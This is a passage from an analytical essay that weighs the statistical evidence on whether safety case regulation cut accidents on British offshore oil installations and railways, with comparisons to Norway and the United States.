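The absolute figures are also open to doubt. The 13 installations had about 8% of the offshore workforce. If everyone offshore had faced the average risk calculated for these installations, we would expect about 50 deaths a year before the improvements and 15 a year after them. Charles Woolfson, a longstanding critic of the industry, wrote in *Safety on North Sea oil platforms is being hampered by free market philosophy* that 400 people had died in the industry in 25 years, including those on Piper Alpha. That averages 16 a year, so the calculated risk after the improvements was about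 as bad as the industry's actual record. The 13 installations may have been unusually dangerous, or the calculations may have been far too pessimistic. Either way, the 70% reduction is a company forecast rather than a measured effect of safety cases.

### The evaluations that followed

HSE accepted that only the later record could show how much the risk had fallen. It promised a fuller evaluation in 1996, with better data on costs and risks and perhaps a study of accident statistics, but in November 1998 a minister told Parliament that the evaluation was still under way (Hansard, 1998). AUPEC's *Evaluation of the offshore safety legislative regime* (1999), written by Aberdeen consultants for HSE, was probably the result. In 2004 the commission that oversaw HSE judged the requirements fundamentally sound.

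HSE also commissioned a 2003 literature review from the consultants Vectra. It covered the perceived benefits and disadvantages of British safety case regimes, so it could not provide the missing accident comparison.

One HSE-funded project tried to compare the regime with an alternative. In 1996 the government stopped requiring installations to have a certificate of fitness and instead required an independent expert to verify their safety-critical equipment. In HSE's *An evaluation of current legislative requirements for verification*, the researchers tried to estimate what would have happened if the certificates had continued. They could not get enough cost data or separate the effect of verification from everything else happening at the time, so they interviewed people instead.

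The most recent official review also relies mostly on opinion. For *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005 (SI 2005/3117) Post Implementation Review* (2020), HSE asked people whether a safety case was the most effective way to control major accident hazards offshore. Twenty of 21 industry respondents agreed, as did 12 of 14 safety representatives and 13 of 14 HSE inspectors. The one person who disagreed said that the whole management system controls the hazards, "not just one safety case that few people read". HSE gave this little weight because nobody else made a similar comment. Few of the respondents would have had much recent experience of any other regime to compare it with.

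The review documents one practical reform, a cut in the number of safety cases owners had to submit. Under the 1992 regulations, an owner might have to submit 16 over the 25-year life of a production platform. The 2005 regulations, which took effect in April 2006, reduced this to about six. HSE wanted its inspectors to spend less time reading documents and more time on the platforms.

### Oil and gas releases from 1995 to 2011

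Acheampong and fellow economists made the most serious attempt to find an effect in the data. They counted 4,294 hydrocarbon releases, which are leaks of oil or gas, in British waters between 1992 and 2012. Such leaks can lead to major accidents, and the explosion on Piper Alpha began with one.

For the main analysis they used the years from 1995 to 2011 and sorted installations into groups by type, age, water depth and region of the North Sea. Their model says that, for each group in each year:

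expected releases = number of installations × exp(a + b × year + effects of type, age, depth and region)

Each extra year multiplies the rate of releases by exp(b). If safety cases kept reducing risk, b should be negative after allowing for the mix of installations. The estimate of exp(b) was 0.968, which means that releases fell by 3.2% a year. A second model, better suited to data as uneven as these, gave 3.6%. Both results were statistically significant. A fall of 3.2% a year adds up to about 41% over the whole period. (The paper also mentions a fall of 21%, but this seems to come from reading a drop of 0.21 releases a year in an average group as a percentage.)

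Releases became less common, but it is much harder to say that safety cases were the reason. The data start in 1995, after companies had submitted their cases and HSE had accepted many of them, so there is no earlier period to compare. There is no comparison group either, because the regulations covered every installation in the study. Any steady improvement in equipment, training or maintenance would produce the same result, as would the closure of leaky old platforms if the five age bands did not fully capture it.

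The trend also lost statistical significance in both models when the economists added the price of oil. In the first model, the estimated yearly fall shrank from 3.2% to 0.8%. In the second, it grew to 5.1%, but the uncertainty grew too. Oil prices rose over much of the period, so it is hard to separate the effect of time from the effect of price. These data cannot rule out that the price of oil caused the decline, but they do not show that it did.

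The sorting produced 1,020 combinations of group and year, but the models used only 534. The paper also doesn't make clear whether the other 486, which it calls "zero-observations", had no installations or no releases. Leaving them out is harmless if they had no installations. If they had installations but no releases, leaving them out would distort the trend, because such cases should become more common as an industry gets safer.

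The most revealing results are the separate estimates for each year, which do not assume a steady trend:

| Year | Release rate (1995 = 1) | Year | Release rate (1995 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1.02 | 2004 | 1.03 |
| 1997 | 0.96 | 2005 | 0.90 |
| 1998 | 0.98 | 2006 | 0.74 |
| 1999 | 0.95 | 2007 | 0.70 |
| 2000 | 1.08 | 2008 | 0.58 |
| 2001 | 1.01 | 2009 | 0.60 |
| 2002 | 1.00 | 2010 | 0.59 |
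| 2003 | 0.96 | 2011 | 4.71 |

The leak rate changed little for nine years, then fell by about 40% between 2004 and 2008. It stayed at that lower level except in 2011, when the estimate is nearly five times the starting level. The paper does not explain the 2011 figure, which looks more like a data problem than a real surge in leaks.

The flat years count against the claim that safety cases steadily reduced releases. If the 1992 regulations caused the fall, they took a decade to do it. A supporter could reply that the regulations had their main effect before 1995, when companies were writing their first cases and spending most heavily, and that the flat years were the new, safer level. The data cannot show whether this is right, but they suggest that ten years under the regime, with a new case due every three years, did not by themselves reduce the number of releases.

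The record for the worst leaks is more encouraging. HSE and the industry classify releases as minor, significant or major. The regression counts them all equally, although a major release is far more likely to lead to an explosion. According to Acheampong and colleagues, major releases fell by about 80%, from an average of 19 a year in 1997/98 to 3.6 in 2011/12. That decline was well under way before 2004. These are raw counts, not adjusted for the number or type of installations, but they are probably a better starting point for defending the regime than the regression is.

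### Did an inspection campaign cause the later fall?

Something seems to have changed around 2004, and HSE's inspections are an obvious possible cause. Between 2004 and 2007 HSE ran a campaign called Key Programme 3 (KP3) on "asset integrity", meaning whether companies kept their equipment fit to prevent and contain accidents. Inspectors visited about 100 installations and looked closely at the maintenance of safety-critical equipment.

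The timing fits very well with the idea that the campaign reduced leaks. The release rate was 1.03 in the year the campaign began, 0.70 in the year it ended and 0.58 a year later. The campaign could plausibly have had this effect, since poor maintenance causes leaks and an inspector can order a company to fix it.

But other things changed at the same time. The 2005 regulations moved HSE's effort from reading safety cases to visiting platforms. The price of oil more than doubled between 2004 and 2008, which gave companies more money for maintenance and more reason to avoid shutdowns. The industry also ran its own campaigns to reduce leaks. Acheampong and colleagues had no information on how HSE targeted its inspections, so their model cannot separate the effects of these changes.

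A better test is possible in principle, because HSE holds the release reports and knows which installations KP3 inspectors visited and when. If inspections caused the fall, releases should have dropped sooner and further on the 100 or so inspected installations than on the rest. The comparison could be biased, because HSE may have inspected the worst installations first and companies may have fixed problems on the others in case they were next.

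Even if KP3 did cause the fall, the safety case regime could deserve part of the credit. The regulations required companies to identify their safety-critical equipment and have an independent expert verify it, which gave inspectors a list to work from. The benefit would then come from people checking the equipment against the documents, so a regime that accepted safety cases without inspecting the equipment should not be expected to produce the same result.

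Inspectors found many problems on installations with accepted safety cases. Hazards describes 30 inspections of external corrosion between 2007 and 2010. The condition of the installations ranged from good to poor, and eight companies received a total of ten enforcement notices. Woolfson reported that 11 important safety valves had failed to work properly during a shutdown of Piper Bravo, the platform that replaced Piper Alpha.

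Major and significant releases then rose from 61 in 2008/09 to 85 in 2009/10, an increase that would happen by chance only about 5% of the time. Critics linked it to the number of offshore inspectors, which fell from 98 to 94 over the same period, but a loss of four inspectors is a small change to explain the rise.

### Releases and deaths up to 2026

Serious releases have since become much rarer. The figures below for 2024 onwards are provisional and come from two reports from the trade body Offshore Energies UK (OEUK), *Quarterly Offshore Hydrocarbon Release Report 2025* (2026) and *Quarterly Offshore Hydrocarbon Release Report 2026* (2026).

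| Period | All releases | Significant | Major |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 92 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 67 | 19 | 0 |
| January to March 2026 | 17 | 4 | 1 |

Serious releases fell by nearly 80%, from 85 in 2009/10 to 19 in 2025. Part of this reflects a shrinking industry, so the rate per installation has fallen by less. Total releases fell from 92 in 2024 to 67 in 2025, but most of that drop was in releases that companies reported only because of a European directive covering less dangerous leaks. These fell from 30 to 11, and without them the total fell from 62 to 56.

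OEUK's *Health & Safety Insight 2025* (2025) reports no major releases in the five years to the end of 2024, and there were none in 2025. The next one occurred on 22 February 2026, when about 500 kilograms of hydraulic oil escaped on Piper Bravo.

Deaths have also become rare. The trade publication Oil & Gas Advancement reported eight in the ten years to 2014/15, and HSE (2022) reported four in the ten years to 2021. These totals leave out helicopter crashes, which killed 27 people in the first of those decades. With those deaths included, the average for that decade was about 3.5 a year, far below the 15 a year that the 1995 risk calculations would imply for the whole workforce. The calculations could still have been right, because they included the chance of a disaster, and a single accident as bad as Piper Alpha would have raised the decade's average above 15 a year.

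No accident on an installation in British waters has killed ten or more people in the 33 years since the regulations came into force, and supporters of the regime often mention this. Two earlier accidents did: the collapse of the drilling rig *Sea Gem* in 1965, which killed 13, and Piper Alpha. But if the yearly risk had never changed, there would still have been about a one in five chance of both disasters falling in the earlier period, so the record since then is only mildly encouraging.

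According to Astutis, a safety training company, HSE's figures for 2024 show no deaths, but inspectors rated 30% of the topics they assessed as poor or worse. HSE warned in *Offshore process isolation failures present major accident hazard risk* (2025) that failure to isolate equipment properly is still one of the main causes of releases. Isolating equipment means shutting it off from oil and gas before people work on it and keeping it shut off until it is safe to restart. HSE said it still finds serious isolation failures, 37 years after the night crew on Piper Alpha started a pump with a missing valve.

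## Offshore safety in countries with and without safety cases

We cannot tell from Britain's own figures what would have happened in its waters without safety cases, but other countries drilled for oil over the same years under different rules, often using the same companies. The comparison between countries became a political issue after 20 April 2010, when BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. The accident killed 11 people, injured 17 and caused an enormous oil spill.

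### The argument after Deepwater Horizon

American offshore rules were mostly prescriptive and had large gaps. *Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011) found no meaningful rules on cementing a well or on negative-pressure testing, in which the crew lowers the pressure in a well to see whether oil or gas leaks in. According to *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (Chemical Safety Board, 2016), BP's own list of risks for that well included a stuck pipe but not a blowout.

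The National Commission recommended something similar to the British safety case, starting with very deep wells and other frontier areas. The Interior Department and the consultants Det Norske Veritas also favoured safety cases. In October 2010, however, the government made a voluntary industry programme compulsory. Companies had to run a Safety and Environmental Management System (SEMS), which meant analysing hazards, controlling changes and arranging audits. They did not have to persuade a regulator that an installation was safe before starting work. The European Union went further in 2013, with a directive based broadly on the British system.

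In the American debate, Leveson (2011) wrote in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* that some industries with safety cases and goal-based rules, such as offshore oil, had "much higher accident rates". Wilkinson, in a review with the same title, replied that Leveson gave no source and that published North Sea data did not support the claim.

It isn't clear what Leveson was comparing the rates with. Offshore oil may well be more dangerous than most industries, but it was dangerous before it had safety cases. If Leveson meant that accidents became more common afterwards, the British figures suggest the opposite, since serious leaks and deaths have both fallen. But the data Wilkinson cited are a weak rebuttal because they start in the late 1990s, several years after the regime began, so they don't show what the rates were before it.

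Wilkinson also had a stake in the answer, because he had helped HSE develop the British regime and was later the main architect of Australia's offshore regulator. By 2014 he was advising the Chemical Safety Board on its Deepwater Horizon investigation, and the board's report quotes him on the benefits of safety cases. He may still be right, but we shouldn't count him and the board as independent supporters.

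Leveson and Wilkinson agree that there are few rigorous studies, but they disagree about whether the US Navy's submarine programme, which Leveson used as a comparison, is a good one. Wilkinson objects that the Navy is one organisation running a few types of submarine, whereas offshore installations vary widely in design and belong to many companies, so uniform rules suit the installations less well.

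### Would the British system work in America?

*Lessons from the North Sea* (Steinzor, 2011) argued that the United States should not adopt safety cases. British companies keep theirs confidential, while American environmental permits are public. The Gulf of Mexico had about 3,500 offshore facilities and 55 inspectors, far too few to examine and enforce thousands of long documents. Steinzor also thought that British law tolerated more risk than American law should.

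This last argument understates what British law can require of companies. HSE valued a life at £1 million (then about $1.6 million), compared with the $8.8 million that the US Environmental Protection Agency used. Steinzor treats the £1 million as the most a British company need spend to save a life, but the gross disproportion test can require more. Steinzor's own paper mentions a usual multiplier of six, which would bring the British figure to about $9.5 million. Similarly, the yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 is a ceiling, and the duty to reduce risk continues below it.

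The best evidence in Steinzor's paper comes from HSE's KP3 campaign. Inspectors rated the physical condition of more than half the installations they visited as poor. They also tested the ventilation systems that should seal a temporary refuge against smoke and gas, and found some degree of failure in 64% of the tests. So the 1992 regulations seem to have helped get refuges built, but a decade later many of those refuges might not have kept the gas out.

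Steinzor also asked why BP, which had worked under the British regime for years, had not brought better safety habits to the Gulf. BP had problems in Britain too. According to the National Commission, a gas line ruptured on BP's Forties Alpha platform in November 2003 and flooded the platform with methane. The day was windy, and the gas did not ignite. BP admitted that it had broken the law by letting pipes corrode.

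Whether Macondo counts against safety cases depends on how they are supposed to work. If writing them improves a company's safety culture everywhere it operates, Macondo counts against them, because BP already wrote them for its operations in other countries. If they work because a regulator can challenge or refuse them, there is no reason to expect a benefit in waters where no regulator does this.

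Hopkins takes the second view. He argues that the United States already had two of the five features of a working regime, since companies had a duty to manage hazards and workers increasingly participated. It lacked the other three: a duty to make the case to the regulator, a regulator competent to judge it, and an ALARP duty. The director of the American offshore regulator had reportedly said, "We will do very few audits ourselves." Hopkins would expect a safety case to go unused under those conditions. He and Steinzor therefore agree that safety cases need many expert inspectors. They differ mainly on whether to campaign for such a regulator or assume that Congress will never pay for one.

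Hopkins admits that direct evidence of effectiveness is hard to find. He quotes a 2006 study for HSE, which found "no direct evidence" that the similar regime for onshore chemical sites was reducing the risk of major accidents. The researchers added that they would not expect a statistically robust effect on such rare events. Hopkins relies on expert opinion instead. His five conditions may well be right, but they make the theory hard to refute, because a supporter can blame almost any failure on a weak regulator.

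Steinzor's alternative was to require the best available fail-safe technology, train workers to use it and impose heavy liability on companies. British history suggests that detailed requirements can take years to write. According to Paterson (2011), in *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore*, an inquiry into the loss of the *Sea Gem* in 1965 led Britain to adopt detailed rules, which officials did not finish until 1980. The rules on controlling wells came last, five years after the Forties field began production. Paterson sees the KP3 findings as a reason to improve the British regime rather than abandon it, though he too advises against copying it wholesale.

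### Norway's different route

Norway is a better comparison for Britain than the United States is. It also produces oil from the North Sea, and it also reformed its rules after a disaster, the 1980 capsizing of the floating hotel *Alexander Kielland*, which killed 123 people. Its regulations mostly set goals, as Britain's do.

Norway, however, requires companies to get permission from the regulator, Havtil, at particular stages, rather than to have a single safety case accepted. Havtil's *Consents* page lists examples, such as permission for Equinor to use the drilling rig *Transocean Spitsbergen*. The framework regulations that Havtil enforces also provide for an "acknowledgement of compliance" for certain mobile installations.

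*Regulatory approaches* (Jain and colleagues, 2017) counts Norway as a safety case country alongside Britain and Australia. The Chemical Safety Board treats the Norwegian model as distinct, despite the many features it shares with the other two. The board's classification fits better here because the question is whether the written case itself prevents accidents.

Even so, Norway's record only partly separates the effects of goal-setting regulation from those of the safety case. Norwegian companies still analyse their risks, submit documents and wait for permission, so a regulator can stop them. They also face some fixed requirements. *Worldwide improvement in offshore risk levels* (Vinnem, 2023) gives the example of free-fall lifeboats, which production installations must have. It says Norway is the only country to add minimum technical requirements to its goals, but Wilkinson says Britain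 and Australia also combine goals with fixed requirements. If Norway's record is as good as Britain's, a country can do well without safety cases, though they might still help a country that lacks Norway's other protections.

### What the accident figures show

These are the main comparisons. The first three come from a chart published by the National Commission, and I use the ratios that Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* gives from that chart. The rest come from Vinnem, except for the American date.

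| Measure | Years | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per hour worked, from the drilling contractors' association | 2004–09 | US rate five times Europe's |
| Deaths per hour worked, from the oil and gas producers' association | 2004–09 | North American rate nearly four times Europe's |
| Deaths per hour worked, from a forum of national regulators | 2007–09 | US rate eight times that of Britain, Norway and the Netherlands combined |
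| Fatality rate, from the same forum | 2010–20 | Norway by far the lowest of the countries that reported any deaths |
| Latest fatal major accident on an installation | To 2021 | Norway 1985, Britain 1989, United States 2010 or later |
| Major and significant gas leaks, adjusted for production and hours worked | 2011–20 | Norway and Britain lowest, followed by Australia and the Netherlands |

The National Commission thought the safety gap between America and Europe reflected differences in culture and regulation, because many of the same companies work in both places. This is a reasonable inference, but it doesn't isolate the effect of safety cases. "Europe" includes Norway, and the commission's chapter treats a safety management system and a safety case as the same thing, while Hopkins and the Chemical Safety Board distinguish them. The work also differs, since the Gulf has thousands of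 facilities, many of them close to shore, and British waters have a few hundred. The producers' association also counts transport accidents, which a platform's safety case does little to prevent.

The number of deaths behind these ratios can be very small. Steinzor reproduces the drilling contractors' figures for 2007 to 2009, which companies submitted voluntarily and nobody audited:

| 2007–09 | US waters | European waters |
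|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | 112.9 million | 106.0 million |
| Deaths | 5 | 1 |
| Deaths per 100 million hours | 4.4 | 0.9 |
| Lost-time injuries per million hours | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| All recordable injuries per million hours | 5.8 | 4.8 |

The American death rate is nearly five times the European rate. But if the risk per hour had been the same in both places, the chance that at least five of the six deaths would be American would still have been about one in eight. European drillers had more injuries that kept someone off work. Vinnem's data show the same pattern in Norway, which has the lowest fatality rate and the highest rate of severe injuries. Perhaps Norwegian companies report injuries more fully or define "severe" more broadly. In any case, injury rates are a poor guide to the risk of an explosion, as Steinzor acknowledges.

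Fatality rates from different sources also need converting before we can compare them. The American figures above use hours worked. Vinnem uses exposure hours, which include workers' off-duty time on the installation and usually total about twice the hours worked. His rate for Norwegian mobile drilling units is 0.67 deaths per 100 million exposure hours, or about 1.3 per 100 million hours worked. This is still well below the American rate of 4.4, but it is a 20-year average ending in 2021.

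Major accidents are closer to what safety cases are meant to prevent. Vinnem defines a major accident as an event, such as a large spill, fire, explosion or structural failure, that could kill several people, so an event that kills one person can qualify. The Norwegian accident in 1985, a shallow gas blowout on the rig *West Vanguard*, qualified although it killed one worker. Vinnem counts helicopter crashes separately, although he estimates that they account for about half of offshore workers' risk of death worldwide.

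Norway's run without a fatal major accident began seven years before Britain passed its safety case regulations. Britain's run is also good, but shorter. Vinnem lists 12 known major accidents worldwide from 2015 to 2022, in countries including Mexico, Azerbaijan, China and the United States. None was in Britain, Norway or Australia. If Britain and Norway together did a tenth of the world's offshore work, they would have a 28% chance of avoiding all 12 by luck alone. If they did a fifth, the chance would be 7%.

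Gas leaks are common enough to give the most useful comparison. Britain and Norway have the lowest rates, and Australia, which has safety cases, is close behind. This fits the view that demanding, goal-setting regulation works, but it doesn't show whether safety cases themselves make a difference. Australia also had safety cases when its Montara well blew out in 2009. Excluding Mexico, which seems to count leaks differently, Denmark, which had to adopt the European directive partway through the period, has one of the three highest leak rates. Vinnem says he does not know what size of leak each country reports, so small differences in rank mean little.

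The Norwegian trend makes it look more plausible that leaks fell in Britain because of something the two countries share, such as high oil prices or the same operating companies. British leaks fell between 2004 and 2008. Norwegian precursor events, which include leaks, structural damage and ships on a collision course, fell clearly over an overlapping period, from 2005 to 2013, then stayed at about three a month. HSE's inspection campaign might explain the British fall, but it cannot have had much effect on Norwegian platforms. The two falls could still have separate causes.

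### The worldwide fall in deaths

Deaths from everyday accidents have fallen almost everywhere. According to Vinnem, the occupational fatality rate among members of the International Association of Oil & Gas Producers fell from 3.0 per 100 million exposure hours in 2004 to 0.31 in 2021, or about 12% a year. These companies work under many kinds of law.

A country cannot credit its own regulations with an improvement that happened everywhere. If its fatality rate fell by 80% over those years, its regulations would look successful in a simple before-and-after study, but the worldwide rate fell by 90%. To show that the regulations had an effect, researchers would have to show that the country improved faster than others, or at least faster than countries that started at a similar level. The starting level matters because a country that has already made the easy improvements has less room to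 improve. For example, occupational risk on Norwegian production installations fell by a factor of almost four between 2006 and 2021, less than the worldwide fall but from a lower base.

There are two reasons not to subtract the worldwide trend mechanically. First, safety cases may have contributed to it. The National Commission noted that many companies in the Gulf were used to the European approach from their rigs in the North Sea and Canada. If they brought good practices to the Gulf, comparing countries would understate the benefit of safety cases.

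The statistics are also incomplete. Several large national companies, including Petrobras and Pemex, do not belong to the association, and Vinnem fears that only the more responsible companies join. Even members' data may have gaps. News reports described two deaths on a production vessel off Ivory Coast in 2021, a year for which the association recorded no offshore deaths in Africa.

The tenfold fall is also in everyday deaths, whereas safety cases should be judged on major accidents. Those have continued, and they caused six of the seven worst peaks in the worldwide fatality rate over about 20 years. The trend therefore badly weakens any claim that safety cases explain the drop in everyday deaths in British waters. It is much less relevant to whether they prevent disasters, but the problem for that claim is that Norway's record on disasters is just as good as Britain's.

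### The proposal for American refineries

The Chemical Safety Board then made the same argument for onshore facilities. In August 2012 a pipe ruptured at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, and more than 15,000 residents sought medical attention after the resulting fire. In response, the board proposed a safety case regime as an alternative to the federal Process Safety Management rules of 1992.

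Those rules already require refineries to analyse hazards and to control changes to their equipment. The Chemical Safety Board argues that a company can comply by "checking the box" for each activity without reducing the risk. The rules don't require the company to reduce the risk as low as reasonably practicable, or to persuade a regulator in advance that it has done so. The board makes the same criticism of SEMS offshore.

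Jain and colleagues tried to test whether the safety case approach had done better by collecting data on major incidents, spills and deaths in oil and gas operations in the United States, Britain, Norway and Australia. They concluded that no system could be called superior. They describe the data as incomplete and call for consistent reporting, so their conclusion reflects a lack of good evidence and doesn't show that the systems are equally safe. Their comparison also tells us less about the effect of the safety case document itself because they group Norway with the safety case countries.

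They also point out that in several accidents around the world, companies had identified the hazards correctly but then failed in day-to-day operations, which should worry supporters of both systems. More analysis would have done little to prevent those accidents, but an inspector might have prevented them by checking that people followed the analysis.

Leveson (2014) raised a more technical objection in an email discussion titled *The Next Accident Awaits*. She wrote that regulators were moving towards setting goals before engineers had techniques for determining whether a system met them, and that a review cannot make up for inadequate methods of analysis. This applies most strongly to new technology, where engineers lack the decades of experience they have with an ordinary relief valve.

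There was also a legal obstacle, because the White House budget office reviews major federal regulations and expects their benefits to exceed their costs. Hopkins points out that the benefits of preventing rare disasters are extremely hard to quantify. In a separate paper on this obstacle, Hopkins notes that the rules allow officials to describe benefits in words when they cannot quantify them. But the office still preferred numerical estimates, and nobody had good ones.

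The proposal failed. California rewrote its refinery safety rules in 2017 without adopting safety cases, and the federal rules of 1992 remain in force. In the Macondo report it finished in 2016, the Chemical Safety Board still wanted companies to document their major hazards, reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable and face a well-funded regulator, but it now accepted that the United States could adopt these features without the whole British system.

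## British railways: safety cases required in 1994, dropped in 2006

Britain's railways had to write safety cases from 1994 to 2006, so we can compare accident rates before, during and after the requirement, rather than between countries. If the requirement prevented crashes, we might expect the accident rate to fall faster after 1994 and to rise, or at least fall more slowly, after 2006.

### The 1994 rules and the Ladbroke Grove collision

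Before privatisation, the state-owned British Rail ran both the tracks and the trains. The government then split it up, putting one company, Railtrack, in charge of the tracks and signals while many others ran the trains. *The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 1994* required safety cases for both train and station operations. A safety case had to explain, among other things, how the company would manage contractors and deal with emergencies. The company then had to keep the case up to date and follow it.

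HSE examined Railtrack's safety case, but Railtrack examined those of the train companies. Railtrack therefore judged the safety of its own customers.

On 5 October 1999 a Thames Trains service passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove in west London and hit a First Great Western train head-on. The crash killed 31 people and injured more than 350, according to the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), which now regulates the railways. Lord Cullen, who had investigated Piper Alpha, led the inquiry. The Independent reported that Cullen accused Railtrack of "institutional paralysis" and of "a lamentable failure" to respond to two earlier incidents in which trains had passed red signals.

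Railtrack had been working under the safety case regulations for five years and had warnings from real incidents, but didn't act on those warnings. Because it hadn't overlooked the hazard, more analysis in the safety case would not necessarily have helped.

New regulations in 2000 gave HSE the final decision on the train companies' safety cases. Railtrack still scrutinised them, but now only made a recommendation to HSE. Companies also needed an annual audit by an outside body.

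### What replaced the safety case in 2006

The 2006 change came from a European directive meant to create a common system of railway safety regulation across Europe. The new rules did carry out some of Cullen's recommendations, but those were about safety-critical work, such as ensuring that the people doing it are competent and not too tired. *The Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations 2006* (2006) mostly took effect on 10 April, and the rest in October.

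Train companies now needed a safety certificate, and Network Rail, which had taken over from Railtrack, needed an equivalent authorisation. The Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations* (2006) describes the differences:

| | Safety case (2000 rules) | Safety certificate (2006 rules) |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator's acceptance before operating | Required | Required |
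| Duration | No expiry date, but a review after three years | Five years at most |
| Power to revoke | No | Yes |
| Important changes to safety arrangements | Regulator had to agree first | Company only had to notify the regulator |
| Annual outside audit | Required | Not required |
| Safety management system | Company had to describe one and follow it | Company had to establish one that addressed its risks |

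The certificate also needed less detail than a safety case. Preparing a safety case cost a train company between £70,000 and £120,000, and the department guessed that preparing a certificate would cost 70% as much.

The department hoped that inspectors would spend less time reading safety cases and more time checking what companies did, much as HSE hoped offshore. It did not expect a "step change" in safety, and it could not estimate how many accidents the shift would prevent. HSE had already commissioned an *Evaluation of The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations*, which covered the regulations' effect on safety since 1994. The department used that study's cost figures, so it would presumably also have used a good estimate of accidents prevented if the study had contained one.

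The change was expected to save little money, if any. On the main line, the department's estimates ranged from a saving to society of £5.7 million over ten years to a cost of £0.6 million. The department put the cost of main line deaths and injuries over the same period at £1.1 billion, so a rise of just over 0.5% in that cost would cancel even the largest estimated saving. Nobody could detect such a small rise in the accident record, so the decision rested on a judgement that the extra paperwork did very little for safety.

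### Fatal accidents before, during and after

The best data come from *Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways* (Evans, 2020), which lists 81 fatal collisions, derailments and overruns between 1967 and 2019. Evans counts collisions with road vehicles separately, including the Great Heck crash of 2001, which killed ten people.

The model treats accidents as random events whose rate changes steadily over time:

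expected accidents in a period = a × train-kilometres × exp(b × year)

Here a sets the overall level of risk and b is the yearly trend. Evans estimated that accidents per train-kilometre fell by 7.4% a year, with a standard error of 0.9 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5.6% to 9.2%. A single trend fits the whole period well, so explaining the data does not require a sudden change in 1994 or 2006.

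The first two columns below group the accidents on Evans's list by the dates of the regulations. The third adds two later accidents from the *Annual Health and Safety Report 2024/25* by RSSB, the rail industry's safety body. The derailment at Carmont in 2020 killed three people, and the collision at Talerddig in 2024 killed one.

| | Before: 1967–93 | During: 1994–2005 | After: 2006–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
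| Fatal accidents | 71 | 9 | 3 |
| Deaths | 261 | 59 | 5 |
| Train-kilometres (billion) | 11.6 | 5.8 | About 10.4 |
| Fatal accidents per billion train-km | 6.1 | 1.5 | 0.3 |

(The last column assumes 0.5 billion train-kilometres a year from 2020, a little less than in 2019 because of the pandemic.)

The accident rate was 75% lower during the regime than before it, and about 80% lower again after the regime ended. Railways were probably getting safer throughout, so a simple before-and-after comparison is misleading, because it would imply that introducing safety cases prevented accidents and that removing them prevented even more.

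To test whether introducing safety cases reduced accidents, we can fit the same model only to the years before 1994 and extend it. The fitted trend falls by 5.2% a year and predicts about 12 fatal accidents between 1994 and 2005, but it is uncertain enough that the prediction could reasonably be anything from 6 to 26. There were nine, which could be about two-thirds fewer than the earlier trend would have produced, or more than it would have produced.

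Other European railways also became safer. PACTS, the Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety, summarises another paper by Evans, which covers the 28 countries then in the European Union, plus Norway and Switzerland. Fatal collisions and derailments per train-kilometre fell by 5.6% a year from 1990 to 2019 (95% confidence interval 4.2% to 7.1%). The figure includes Britain, but British rules can't explain much of the fall, just as they can't explain much of the worldwide fall in offshore deaths.

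### Train protection, old carriages and privatisation

Automatic train protection stops a train that is about to pass a red signal or is going too fast. Evans classifies four of the nine accidents during the regime, including Ladbroke Grove, as preventable by this system. Those four caused 44 of the 59 deaths.

Britain chose a simpler version, the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), which was in wide use by the end of 2003. Evans's estimates for that year were 4.1 expected deaths a year without TPWS and 2.5 with it, a reduction of about 40%. Separate, prescriptive regulations made in 1999, shortly before Ladbroke Grove, had required companies to fit train protection. That requirement probably did more for safety than any other single change whose effect we can estimate.

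TPWS does not explain the whole improvement, because accidents that train protection could not have prevented also became rarer, falling from four in 1992–96 to one in 1997–2001. Better management of track and trains could be the reason, and safety cases might have contributed. But the number stayed at one in 2002–06 and again in 2007–11, after the 2006 change. These numbers are too small to support much of a conclusion.

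The 1999 regulations also required companies to withdraw "Mark 1" carriages, which gave passengers less protection in a crash, but this change probably mattered less. Accidents involving Mark 1 or older carriages killed an average of 5.0 people, compared with 4.3 for newer ones, a difference Evans found was not statistically significant. None of the seven fatal accidents between 1995 and 2005 involved Mark 1 carriages, so withdrawing them can't explain much of the later fall.

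Privatisation is the hardest change to account for because it began in the same year as the safety case regulations. We cannot separate their effects using the accident figures. If splitting up the railway made it more dangerous and safety cases made it safer, the two effects could have cancelled out and left a smooth trend.

### Did removing the requirement do any harm?

Extending the 1967–2005 trend gives about seven fatal accidents for 2006 to 2024. Reducing that by 40% as a rough allowance for the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) leaves about four, compared with the three that occurred.

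If dropping safety cases had doubled the risk, we would have expected nearly nine accidents, and the chance of three or fewer would have been about 3%. With a 50% increase in risk, that chance would have been about 11%. A very large increase therefore looks unlikely, but a moderate one could easily have gone unnoticed. The projection could be wrong by a factor of two, so we cannot firmly rule out even a doubling.

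The Grayrigg derailment, the first accident in this period, is also hard to assign to either set of rules. It happened in February 2007, less than a year after the new rules began. The department had expected the changeover to take up to about two years, so Network Rail may still have been working under its old safety case.

More frequent events give the same impression. Fatal collisions between trains and road vehicles fell from 5.8 per billion train-kilometres in 1994–2005 to 2.7 in 2006–19. Motorists cause many of these collisions, so the rate only partly reflects how well railway companies manage safety. RSSB also uses precursor events and expert judgement to estimate risk, in a model covering about 130 kinds of accident. Its estimate for collisions, derailments and overruns fell from 3.6 deaths a year in 2005 to 2.7 in 2008 and 2.3 in 2016. The 2016 figure is more than twice Evans's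 estimate for that year, so several years with few accidents don't mean the risk has gone.

The latest official reports do not show a clear reversal. RSSB says the Talerddig collision happened in slippery conditions. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) investigated a relatively high number of fatal accidents in 2025, but its *Annual Report for 2025* still describes the railways as "statistically ever-safer". RAIB investigates many kinds of accident, so its total is not comparable with Evans's.

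Responsibility for rail safety also moved in April 2006, from HSE to the Office of Rail Regulation, as ORR was then called. Better inspection by the new regulator could have hidden some harm from losing safety cases, while worse inspection could have made the switch to certificates look worse than it was.

### What the official reviews asked

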